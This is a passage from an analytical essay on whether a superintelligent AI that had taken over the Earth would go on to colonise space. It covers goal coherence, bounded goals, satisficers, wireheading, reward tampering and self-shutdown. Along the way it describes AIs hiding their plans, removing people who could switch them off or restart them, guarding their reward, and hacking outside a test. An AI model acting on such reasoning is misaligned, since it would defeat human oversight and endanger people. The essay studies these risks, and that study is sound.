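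Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates this with a creature that lies twitching on the ground. If we say that its utility function gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, it is a perfect maximiser. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home may have wanted a short trip rather than fallen for a money pump. An AI that sits idle on Earth forever therefore fits the theory as well as one that fills the galaxy.

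*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that the theorems people cite don't prove the claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. One of the conditions is *completeness*, which requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

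Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone exactly indifferent between them would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Someone who still couldn't say which was better with the dollar added has a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

Such a person could also lose a dollar by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album, and later swapping the album for the egg alone. But their preferences don't force them to make both trades. To prevent the loss, Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. He shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences.

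Suppose an AI has a preferential gap between launching probes and staying at home, but would rather launch now than in a century, when a few hundred more galaxies will be out of reach. If it passes up the first chance, Thornley's policy rules out launching later, because a late launch is worse than the early one it turned down. It then stays at home permanently, unless waiting brings improvements that make a late launch no worse. Without the policy, it might choose arbitrarily each time it could launch. If it had a 1% chance of launching each year, it would have about a one in 23,000 chance of still being at home after 1,000 years.

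Thornley's argument shows that a capable agent could have preferences like these, not that a superintelligence would. Grace makes a similar point about Shah's twitching creature, arguing that the coherence argument can be useful without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. It also matters what the agent really wants, which an observer can't always tell from its actions.

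In one of Grace's examples, an assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes. It then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the $5 one. It could have wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it wants to save money and get a good membership, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

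Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated. It will then waste less and be better at pursuing what it already wanted. She doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not apply at all to a system without anything like preferences.

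Pressure to have consistent preferences can come from the agent itself, from its builders, or from competition with more consistent agents. After a takeover, the builders and the competitors on Earth are probably gone, so any pressure would come mainly from the AI itself. The takeover is some evidence that the AI can pursue one aim through a long plan, but it can do that without having consistent preferences about everything. Its preferences about distant galaxies may never have affected its actions before, in which case training and experience would have had little chance to correct them.

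### How consistent are current models?

Two studies of language models support different answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and tested how well the choices fitted a single ranking. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, like the one with iron, copper and nickel, was below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices.

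Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes instead. They had models attempt the same task repeatedly and divided the error into *bias*, which is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, which changes between attempts. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has only bias, and one that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has only variance. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal should show mostly bias. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models did not reliably have a smaller share of variance, and in several experiments they had a larger one.

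The results are compatible, because a model can give consistent answers about which outcomes it prefers and still act erratically during a long task. Neither study settles much about a superintelligence. The first relies on choices between short descriptions, which may not match what a model would do with real power. The second tested systems that often fail at long tasks, but an AI would have to succeed at a very long task to take over the Earth.

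*Contra strong coherence* accepts that a planner that always picks the best plan for a single goal makes sense in theory, but asks whether anyone will build one. Even if someone does, consistency alone won't make it expand, because an AI that wants to look after one garden can be as consistent as a paperclip maximiser.

### How much is enough?

Whether a consistent goal would lead an AI to expand also depends on how the AI's score changes as it gets more resources. If the score has no upper limit, the goal is *unbounded*. A paperclip maximiser's goal is unbounded, and its score rises in a straight line as its resources grow.

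An unbounded score can also rise more and more slowly. If it follows the logarithm of the AI's resources, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to the score. Going from one star to all hundred billion in the galaxy takes eleven such increases, and going from there to the 20 billion or so galaxies in the reachable universe takes about ten more, if the galaxies are of similar size. An AI that starts with one star would therefore gain almost as much from the other galaxies as from the rest of its own.

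A *bounded* goal has a highest possible score. A simple example is

U(R) = 1 − e^(−R/R₀)

Here R is the amount of resources the AI has, and R₀ is the amount that takes it 63% of the way to a perfect score of 1. However much more it gains, its score can rise by at most e^(−R/R₀). Suppose R₀ is the resources of one star.

| Stars the AI has | Score | The most that all other stars could add |
|---|---|---|
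| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | Almost exactly 1 | 4×10^−44 |

With 100 stars, this AI would still want another if it could get one without giving up or risking anything. But it would gain so little that almost any risk to what it already had would outweigh the gain.

A bounded goal can still require a lot of space. If R₀ were the resources of a whole galaxy, the AI would need ten galaxies to reach the score that the first AI reached with ten stars. Knowing that a goal is bounded doesn't help much unless we also know the amount of resources at which the AI is nearly satisfied.

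An AI with many goals might need only one unbounded goal to keep expanding. If it had 100 goals and each had an independent 5% chance of being unbounded, the chance of it having no unbounded goals would be about 0.6%. But one of the 100 goals could also be an objection to expansion. If the AI adds up its scores on all its goals and the objection counts for a fixed amount, enough galaxies will outweigh it. If the AI instead objects equally to every star it takes, the size of the universe makes no difference, and it expands only if each star is worth more to it than the objection.

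### Places, deadlines and impatience

An AI might care only about what happens on the Earth, or it might refuse to act anywhere else. In the first case, it can still use other stars to help it plan or to protect the planet.

It would need little energy from them, though. The sun has about five billion years of normal burning left, and only about one two-billionth of its light reaches the Earth. If the AI could remove the sun's hydrogen and fuse it only as fast as the Earth needed the energy, the same fuel would last about ten billion billion years. An AI that wanted to keep one planet warm would therefore have no urgent need for another star's fuel.

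A rule against acting elsewhere would prevent expansion as long as it also covered the AI's copies and anything else the AI built. If the rule covered only the AI's own machinery, the AI could build a second AI without the rule and let that one leave.

Deadlines limit expansion more reliably, because nothing travels faster than light. If an AI wants ten thousand paperclips on Earth in 100 years' time, it can't use anything more than 50 light years away, because the round trip would take too long. If paperclips count wherever they are, the limit is 100 light years. A goal that ends on Friday gives the AI no reason to visit even the nearest star. But "ten thousand paperclips every year" sets a new deadline each year, so the AI has a lasting reason to protect its supply of metal and energy.

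Discounting the future has a more gradual effect than a deadline. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a result 100 years away is worth e^(−1), or about 37%, of its full value. A result a million years away is worth e^(−10,000), or about one part in 10^4,343.

Nearly all the value of expansion then comes from the nearest stars. If the settled region grows at a steady speed in all directions, 99.7% of the discounted value comes from stars settled in the first 1,000 years. In the earlier example of probes that make ten-light-year hops, the edge of that region would be about 17 light years away by then. The AI might still go on from star to star, but at the start it would have little reason to take a risk for the sake of the rest of the galaxy.

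This depends on the discount rate. At one billionth a year, a result a million years away keeps 99.9% of its value, so the AI could be almost as interested in Andromeda as if it didn't discount at all. We have no evidence about which rate, if any, a superintelligence would use for such long periods.

### Has it really finished?

Bostrom doubts that a goal with a fixed target would make an AI stop, though such goals seem the safest. John Danaher explains why in a summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Its cameras and counters could be wrong, so it can never be completely certain that it has made them. Making a few more would slightly raise the chance that it had succeeded. It might also build an enormous computer to look for some obscure way it could have failed. If the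 goal were exactly a million, the AI would have a reason not to make extras, but it could keep counting.

Each check is worth much less than the one before. If a count is wrong one time in a million and the errors are independent, the chance of an unnoticed mistake is at most about one in a million after one successful count and one in a trillion after two. Repeated counts also can't rule out an error that affects all of them, such as a faulty camera. The AI would need a different kind of check for that, and a galaxy full of computers might not provide one.

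Still, the argument holds even if the gain is small. If the AI cares only about whether it has made the paperclips, then once it has made them it has nothing to lose by checking. It could use up the planet, or even accidentally destroy the paperclips, and it would still have made them. An extremely small chance of correcting a mistake would then be enough reason to launch a probe. The AI would have more reason to be cautious if it wanted to keep the paperclips, because the new machines might endanger them.

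A deadline solves the problem differently. Once Friday has passed, the AI can't change whether it made a million paperclips by then. It may still be uncertain whether it did, but finding out would be useless if its goal concerns only the paperclips. It would have no reason to expand or to stop, so its behaviour would depend on how its builders designed it to choose between equally good options.

### Settling for good enough

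Another solution is to build a *satisficer*, an AI that accepts any result above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. It might stop once it is 95% sure that it has made a million paperclips, even if it could become more certain.

Bostrom replies that the AI might not reach 95% in the way a person would expect. Danaher, in the IEET summary, isn't sure what to make of this because he finds it hard to decide how seriously to take such far-fetched possibilities. But the reply does identify a gap in the design, since a threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not which of them the AI will choose. A workshop that makes a million paperclips and a fleet of probes that makes trillions might both meet the threshold.

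Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote "Eternity in six hours", goes further in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). In his example, an AI's goal is met once it can expect at least nine paperclips, which it can reach by being 90% sure that it has made ten. If the AI can rewrite itself, an easy way to meet this goal is to turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser will do at least as well by the same measure.

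A reader replied that an AI whose expected score was already high enough would be satisfied to stay as it was. Another reader found a case in which a satisficer would have to change. Sally the Satisficer goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. Her target is nine. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser, she would turn down the nine to get ten, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss, or by committing to act like one.

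The commenters disagree partly about what a satisficer is. One kind wants its *expected* number of paperclips to reach nine. It would accept a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips, because the average is ten. Another kind counts paperclips only up to nine. It values the same gamble at only 9×10^−100 paperclips, so it would much rather make nine. Armstrong points out that the second kind is already a maximiser with a bounded goal. It will keep reducing small doubts about its count unless something makes it stop.

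The first kind can stop. Under Armstrong's argument it could still become a maximiser, but it doesn't need to once it can easily reach its target another way. An AI in control of the Earth can make ten paperclips without redesigning itself. The argument is more worrying if the target is close to the most the AI could achieve, as Sally's was.

The AI could also remain a satisficer and cause an expansion by accident. One commenter imagines it building a helper that gathers as many resources as possible. The satisficer would stop once it had enough, but the helper would continue unless the satisficer switched it off. A self-copying probe with little or no intelligence could also keep expanding in this way.

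### Making expansion cost something

A cost for acting would stop a bounded AI much sooner than one might expect. Suppose it has the goal in the table above, and subtracts a small amount c from its score for every star it takes. It should stop when the next star would add less than c. With R₀ equal to one star, this happens at about

R = ln(1/c)

The AI stops at about 14 stars if c is one millionth of a perfect score, and at about 28 if c is a million times smaller than that. A paperclip maximiser that gained more from each star than it lost would never stop.

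An AI would limit its expansion to save resources only if saving resources were part of the goal itself. People stop checking that they have locked the door because they have other things to do, and an AI with several goals might stop recounting paperclips for the same reason. But if it were short of energy for its other projects, it would have a reason to launch more probes to collect it.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the same part of Bostrom's book, lists other preferences that make large investments less attractive, such as avoiding risk, caring mainly about the near future and having goals that take little to achieve. In the discussion below it, one reader suggests giving the AI a fixed budget of energy and computing, and a limited area to work in. Such a budget would prevent expansion even if the AI still had doubts about its paperclips, as long as the budget also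 covered everything its copies and helpers used.

Bostrom allows another exception in *Superintelligence*, saying that an AI might stop at its target if its final goal also penalised plans with excessively wide effects on the world. One reader of the guide proposes telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disrupting the world's normal course. The reader argues that if the AI can understand "make ten paperclips", it can understand the rest.

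The harder part may be getting the AI to care about limiting its effects. A takeover, especially one that killed everyone, is about as wide an effect as an AI could have on the Earth. An AI that did this either had no penalty for wide effects, gave the penalty too little weight, or measured effects in a way that left people out. It might still have a penalty for disturbing planets or stars, but whether that prevented expansion would depend heavily on the wording. An AI that wanted to avoid disturbing other galaxies itself would leave them alone, while one that wanted nobody to disturb them might send probes to guard them.

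### Which AIs would hold most of the space?

Even if most AIs had goals that didn't lead them to expand, the few that did expand could end up with nearly everything. Suppose 1,000 AIs each control one star, and just one of them expands. If it leaves the others alone and they don't stop it, it will eventually control almost all of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, and the other 999 AIs together will control about one hundred-millionth of them.

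This is a form of selection, and it doesn't require the successful AI to be consistent or even to have a goal, just as bacteria spread without one. A machine that copied itself automatically could take up more space than a much more intelligent AI that only kept a small garden. Grace also lists this kind of competition as one of three sources of pressure towards consistency, since an AI that wasted its resources might lose to one that didn't.

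Selection is a much weaker reason to expect a single AI to expand. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 1% chance of wanting to expand, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But if one AI has taken over the Earth and prevented anyone from building another, the chance that it wants to expand is still 1%. Its rivals' goals no longer matter, and there may be no rivals within reach.

That could change if it made successors that differed from it. Suppose it settled 1,000 stars with one copy at each, ordered the copies to go no further, and each copy had a one in 10,000 chance of losing that restriction in any century. On average, one copy would lose it every thousand years. That copy could then settle other stars, and its own copies would probably lack the restriction too. To stay small for millions of years, the AI would have to prevent such changes or stop the changed copies before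 they got away.

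## Could a superintelligence simply stop acting?

An AI whose goals call for expansion might still never leave the Earth, because it might stop acting first. It might give itself its reward without earning it, destroy itself, conclude that nothing is worth doing, or fall idle because nobody is left to use it. It might also stop after completing its goal, though it might struggle to be sure it had finished.

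### Taking the reward directly

In *reinforcement learning*, a common way of training AI systems, a program scores the system's behaviour with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A system is *wireheading* if it gets the reward directly instead of doing what its designers meant to reward. The term originally referred to people who stimulate their own brains for pleasure, and Gizmodo's *7 Totally Unexpected Outcomes That Could Follow the Singularity* cites examples in Larry Niven's science fiction.

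Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world. The box changes nothing at first, but at every step the agent can send it a program that alters what the agent is about to observe. They asked which of four ideal agents would use the box to deceive themselves.

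| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | As much reward as possible, with each reward between 0 and 1 | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | To observe as soon as possible that it has reached its goal | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
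| Knowledge-seeking | To learn as much as possible about its environment | Mostly leaves it alone |

An agent can't be certain that such a box exists. If P is the probability it gives to the box existing, and r is the average reward it expects without using the box, then the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

Using the box earns an average of at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone earns at most Pr + (1 − P), even if honest work earns the full reward when there is no box. Using the box therefore earns more whenever the inequality holds. An agent that expects an average of 0.5 from honest work will switch once it is two thirds sure the box exists, while one that expects 0.9 may not switch until it is 91% sure.

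The goal-seeking agent needs much less convincing that the box exists, because in Ring and Orseau's model success loses half its value with each step of delay. If the agent could fake success in three steps and achieve it in ten, it would use the box even if it thought the box had only a 1% chance of existing.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from the box, because the box can only show it what it has programmed the box to show. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes this agent's goal as exploring its world completely. That makes it the least likely of the four agents to stop acting, and it might have a strong reason to explore other galaxies.

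Ring and Orseau argue for most of this without fully proving it, as Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes. Still, the conclusion about the reinforcement-learning agent is hard to avoid, because the agent's only goal is to maximize a number, and the box supplies that number.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach turned the idea into a joke. According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, he tweeted that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function." He named this "theorem" after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*.

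*The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the serious version of the argument that a superintelligence would stop acting. An AI that wants as many smiles as possible could turn the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but feeding its own cameras pictures of smiles or changing the number in its smile counter would be quicker and safer. An AI clever enough to kill everyone would surely notice these shortcuts, so it would take one of them and leave the solar system alone.

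One reader of the essay asks whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. A maximiser has no reason to prefer an easy plan unless effort lowers its score. If hacking the counter had a 99% chance of giving it everything it wanted and a plan that used the whole galaxy had a 99.9% chance, it would choose the second plan.

### The outcome or the signal?

According to Gizmodo, Omohundro argues that AIs would work hard to avoid becoming wireheads because it would harm their goals. His example of a chess robot illustrates why. Suppose the robot keeps its number of wins in a counter that it can edit.

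| Plan | Games won | Number on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Keep playing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Edit the counter and stop playing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A robot that wants to win games will keep playing even if it can edit the counter that records its wins. It judges both plans by its current goal, and it can predict that setting the counter to a million wouldn't win it any games. A robot that wants a high number on the counter will edit it. Extra intelligence wouldn't bring the two robots to the same decision, because both already fully understand the situation.

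The LessWrong essay gives two replies on Bach's behalf. First, if designers reward the robot according to the counter, it may have no reason to care about some truer definition of winning. Second, people who fear AI seem inconsistent, because they expect designers to fail at giving an AI a robust concern for human life, yet expect the same AI to care so robustly about chess that it refuses every opportunity to cheat.

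The second answer is weaker than it looks, because nobody has to succeed in making the AI care about chess in particular. Another reader suggests that training might leave it wanting "some random thing" that happened to go along with its reward, so that it fills the universe with chessboards piled high with microscopic pieces. Such an AI would have no interest in the counter, even though its designers had failed completely. The first answer is right that expansion depends on whether training produces an AI that wants the reward itself or one that wants something in the world.

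Designers could try to produce the second kind. Hibbard proposes that an agent should calculate its score from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. Feeding false smiles to its camera would then not raise the score, because the model would include the fact that the smiles are false. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but notes that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

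Preventing an AI from wireheading would do little to keep it on Earth. An AI that wants real smiles, paperclips or chess games still has the usual reasons to collect matter and energy, and without wireheading there is one less way it might stop.

### Guarding the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would have a reason to interfere with them. Suppose people show a 1 to the AI's camera whenever its work pleases them. The AI could conclude that its goal is to please people, or that its goal is for the camera to see a 1. Everything it has observed fits both explanations, and no later observation could rule out the second. So the AI has a reason to try to control what the camera sees.

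The AI could still not stop acting, because something could damage the camera. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans, and would therefore compete with people for every joule on Earth.

Running the camera would take hardly any energy. A one-watt device could run for about 20 million years on the fusion of one kilogram of hydrogen. But protecting the camera could lead the AI to seek far more resources. If the camera has a one in a million chance of failing each year, the AI can expect about a million years of reward. Halving that risk adds another million years, and halving it again adds two million more. Each reward may be capped at 1, but the total has no upper limit if the AI values all future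 rewards equally.

An AI that looked only 1,000 years ahead would have much less to gain from protecting itself. With the same one in a million risk, perfect protection would add only about half a year of expected reward over the thousand years. The AI might still build the protection, since it wants only reward and has no better use for its time. But it would leave other stars alone if it thought going there could attract trouble.

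The reward might also have no upper limit. An n-bit counter can hold any number up to 2^n − 1, so adding one bit roughly doubles the largest reward it can record. An AI that wanted the highest possible number would have a reason to keep turning planets into memory, so it would expand like a paperclip maximiser even though it was wireheading in the strict sense.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about protection. In the second half of their paper, the environment can alter the agent's code, so the agent has something to lose. In one special case, the only possible alteration replaces the agent with a "simpleton" that makes the box show zeros. The best possible reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. It sets its reward to 1 and devotes the rest of its ability to survival.

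Trying to survive can also make an agent timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it never learns whether the action has become safe. An AI that guarded its reward in this way might avoid space travel for the same reason.

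Seeking a score need not lead an AI to stop acting. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents' interest in how a test was scored led them to act well outside the test and hack another company.

A wirehead could still be harmless to the rest of the universe in a few cases. If it looked only a day ahead, it would never begin a shield that took a year to build. If reaching its goal counted only once, as it does for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, it would have nothing left to gain after faking success. It might also blind itself to approaching dangers, as the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do because they have to replace their observations with false ones. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and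 still see everything else.

Even then, the AI might arrange to be defended. One of the essay's readers imagines it building a second AI to protect its reward, after which the first could keep its reward at the maximum until the sun burned out. The first AI would be idle, but the second would still have the same reasons to gather energy and keep rivals away.

### Choosing to shut down

An AI might also stop by destroying itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines when an ideal agent would do this. It defines death as the point after which an agent observes nothing and takes no further actions. Mathematically, this is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is zero. The agent adds up the rewards it expects to observe, and there are none after death, so it values death at zero without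 being told to.

An agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero. If all its rewards are negative, it will choose certain death whenever it can.

Suppose an AI expects a reward of 0.6 at each of the next ten steps and can either continue or destroy itself immediately. Its designers then subtract 1 from every reward, which changes 0.6 to −0.4.

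| Rewards | Total if it continues | Total if it destroys itself | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | Continues |
| Lowered by 1 | −4 | 0 | Destroys itself |
| Lowered by 1, including the reward for being dead | −4 | −10 | Continues |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's decisions. It does here because death still counts as zero. The last row shows that the effect disappears if the designers give death its own reward and lower that too.

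Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety measure. An AI with such rewards would destroy itself as soon as it became capable enough, instead of improving itself until it was superintelligent. They add that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to do so would be difficult.

If the AI shut itself down, people might restart it, since they would have its code and presumably a reason to want it working. An AI that wanted to avoid all future negative rewards might therefore destroy its backups and disable anyone who could rebuild it. If it killed everyone for this reason and then destroyed itself, a complete takeover would end with no people, no AI and no probes sent into space.

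The result applies to agents that value their own rewards. A paperclip maximiser cares about what happens after its death, because paperclips exist whether or not it observes them. It would compare how many paperclips it expected to exist if it survived and if it didn't. It might shut down so that a better machine could take over its factories, but this would not prevent expansion.

Martin and colleagues also looked at AIXI, an idealised agent that starts without knowing its environment and can learn any environment that a computer could simulate. However dangerous its situation is, it becomes more and more confident that it will survive, because the evidence against this would be its own death, which it never observes. Suppose such an agent starts by giving equal probability to a safe environment and to one where it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. After surviving ten steps, it gives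 the dangerous environment a probability of 26%, and after fifty steps only 0.5%.

This confidence could weaken the reward-guarding AI's reasons to devote ever more resources to protection. But it only covers actions like those the agent has already survived. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that always stays away from a cliff never becomes convinced that it could survive jumping off. A real AI could also learn about danger from the loss of its copies, or from craters on the moon.

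AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently. They show that an agent's preference for survival can depend on where its designers put zero on the reward scale. This is little help in estimating how many superintelligences would want to die, because that depends on whether they value reward at all and how they came to think about shutdown.

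### Deciding that nothing matters

The AI might notice that no fact about the world proves that anyone ought to make paperclips. The philosopher David Hume made the same point about human morality in the eighteenth century. The AI might then decide that its goal is arbitrary, find that every other goal is arbitrary too, and stop acting.

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) presents a similar idea in fiction. Its narrator, a supercomputer built for the American military, loses interest in strategy, lectures its visitors on philosophy and finally falls silent. Lem leaves it unclear whether the machine has stopped thinking or only stopped talking to humans. An AI that had only stopped talking to humans could still be extremely active.

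Nihilism would give the AI a reason to stop only if the AI had some standard by which stopping was better than continuing. Someone who despairs on deciding that life has no meaning usually wanted it to have one. A paperclip maximiser only compares how many paperclips its plans would produce. It could become certain that paperclips had no objective value and still keep launching probes, because giving up would lead to fewer paperclips.

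An AI that had to find out what was truly worth doing, and then do it, would be more likely to stop. If it were completely certain that nothing was worth doing, all its plans would be equally good, but even a small doubt could make one plan better. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that nothing matters and a 1% chance that filling the galaxy with happy minds is worth 100 points. Staying at home scores nothing either way, while expanding scores an average of one point. The AI would therefore expand, unless it thought it equally likely that filling the galaxy would be worth −100. Even if all its plans were tied, it would have no more reason to stop than to do anything else.

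Another reader of the LessWrong essay suggests that a paperclip maximiser might stop if it concluded that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, because adding a trillion more would not increase the total. This depends on how the AI counts. If it counts only paperclips in the region it can affect, or only the difference it makes itself, the existing infinity is irrelevant. Astronomers also don't know whether the universe is infinite, and a small chance that it is finite would again be enough to favour making more.

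Unlike a nihilistic AI, a bored one would still want something, because boredom is a desire for novelty. People get bored because repeating a task gradually stops being rewarding, but an AI would have this tendency only if its designers or training instilled it. An AI that could get bored might have no interest in the hundred-billionth star. But Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent is about the closest thing in the theory to a boredom-driven machine, and it keeps exploring. An AI bored with Earth would have a fairly good reason to send a probe elsewhere.

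An AI could stop because of a fault rather than a decision. It might enter an endless loop, or a new version of its code might fail to start. If each rewrite had a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal error, an AI that rewrote itself 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one. It could reduce this risk by keeping the old version running until it had tested the new one, and a system able to run an industry in space would presumably take such precautions. A fault that appeared only after many years, in every copy at once, would be harder to guard against.

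### Tools without users

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines would stop because they have no minds of their own. His paper is mainly about falling birth rates. He expects humanity to shrink over several centuries while machines take over more and more of its work, and he thinks intelligent species elsewhere may do the same. To explain why those machines don't go on to colonise the galaxy, he says that machines will never become conscious and will remain tools. When the last human dies, they will "no longer be needed" and will cease to operate.

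He doesn't explain how being unneeded would switch a machine off. A thermostat keeps heating an empty house because it responds only to the temperature. Most machines would eventually stop without people, but only because they would run out of fuel or break down. An AI that could find its own energy and make its own spare parts would have neither problem.

Consciousness doesn't appear in the theory of these agents either. Ring and Orseau define an agent by what it observes, how it scores its observations, and how it chooses the action with the highest expected score. A machine that carries out those steps will act the same way whether or not it is conscious. A self-copying probe would need to be conscious only if some part of its job required consciousness, and nobody has identified such a part.

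Dougan's suggestion works better for a system that acts only when somebody gives it an instruction, because it has nothing to do once the instructions end. But this results from the system's design, and a conscious assistant could be designed the same way. Whether the system stops also depends on the last instruction. If someone had asked for a reliable supply of energy and never said when to stop, the system could continue long after its last user had died.

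A takeover makes the suggestion even less plausible. Dougan imagines machines that outlive their users without having done anything to remove them, whereas an AI that killed everyone to take over evidently did not need permission to act. If its goal referred to people, such as carrying out as many requests as possible, it would have a reason to build something that could make requests once nobody was left to make them, and to build many such things if the number of requests mattered.

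### Before or after the takeover?

If Bach is right, an AI would stop long before it could conquer anything, because hacking its own reward would be easier than defeating humanity. A takeover is therefore evidence that the AI doesn't stop easily. Suppose half of all capable AIs are prone to stopping, nine tenths of those stop before they can take over, and all the remaining AIs take over. Then only one in eleven of the AIs that take over is prone to stopping.

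The figures are invented, and the filter catches only tendencies that appear early. For example, an AI might be unable to wirehead safely while people are around. One of the LessWrong commenters points out that an AI that openly hacked its reward would be switched off within days. If it cares about reward over longer periods, it has a reason to hide its plans and remove anyone who could interfere. It may then take over the Earth so that it can wirehead afterwards. The AI that destroys the people who might restart it is a similar case. An AI could also begin to doubt the worth of its goal only late, if it had been too busy to think about the question or had never before had to decide what to do with a galaxy.

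An AI could complete a takeover and then stop, but its reason for stopping would have to be one that had not already come up during a long and difficult plan. A wirehead that looks only a day ahead would hardly have planned for years to reach its reward. One that looks further ahead could have carried out such a plan, but it is also the kind most likely to keep building defences afterwards.

The AI would also have to stop early, or stop everything it had built. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the first probes could leave for other galaxies a few decades after work begins on Mercury. If the AI lost its purpose a century later, probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light would already be tens of light years away. They would stop only if their own reasoning led them to the same conclusion, or if they received an order to stop and were built to obey it. Otherwise they could go on to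 settle their target galaxies even if the AI at home never acted again.

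## Might a cautious AI stay home or expand quietly?

An AI may be unable to recall its probes after launch, so it has a reason to think carefully before launching any. Even an AI with goals that last for billions of years could decide that distant copies of itself were too dangerous to make.

### Ruling from a distance

Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply takes more than eight years. For the far side of the galaxy it takes about 150,000 years, and for Andromeda about five million. A copy of the AI that meets something unexpected can't wait that long for instructions, so the AI has to let it decide for itself.

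*Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a question posted on a worldbuilding forum, argues that the difficulty of controlling distant agents is a reason to stay at home. The writer imagines a superintelligent "Ruler" whose agents need more independence the further away they work. The Ruler can make its agents less intelligent than itself, but humans of ordinary intelligence built the first superintelligence, so an agent clever enough to run a solar system might be clever enough to build a rival. Encryption might prevent an enemy from altering the Ruler's messages, but the enemy could still jam them and leave an outpost to act alone. The Ruler would risk everything for gains that might not matter for hundreds of millions of years. The writer therefore expects the Ruler to send out only machines too simple to rebel, and to stop anyone else from leaving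 the region it controls.

The AI at home would be slow to deal with a rebellion. If a copy 1,000 light years away turned against it, the news would take 1,000 years to reach home, and probes travelling at 10% of light speed would take another 10,000 years to reach the rebel. But the rebel would probably have loyal neighbours about ten light years away, which could notice after ten years and arrive a century later. If the rebel needed 500 years to copy itself, it would still be building its first probe when they arrived. This defence fails if the rebel hides its plans for long enough, or if its neighbours share whatever fault made it rebel.

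### Copying errors

Carl Sagan and William Newman raised a related worry in 1983. They thought that errors would pass from one generation of probes to the next with unforeseeable results (Forgan 2019, *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*). In the worst case, the probes might turn their own makers into more probes. Sagan and Newman expected intelligent beings to avoid building such machines.

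Forgan doubts that a ban would hold, because civilisations rarely act as one and a few people with the right technology could break it. This objection is weaker for an AI that has taken over the Earth, because nobody else is left to break the ban if the AI can control the copies it already has.

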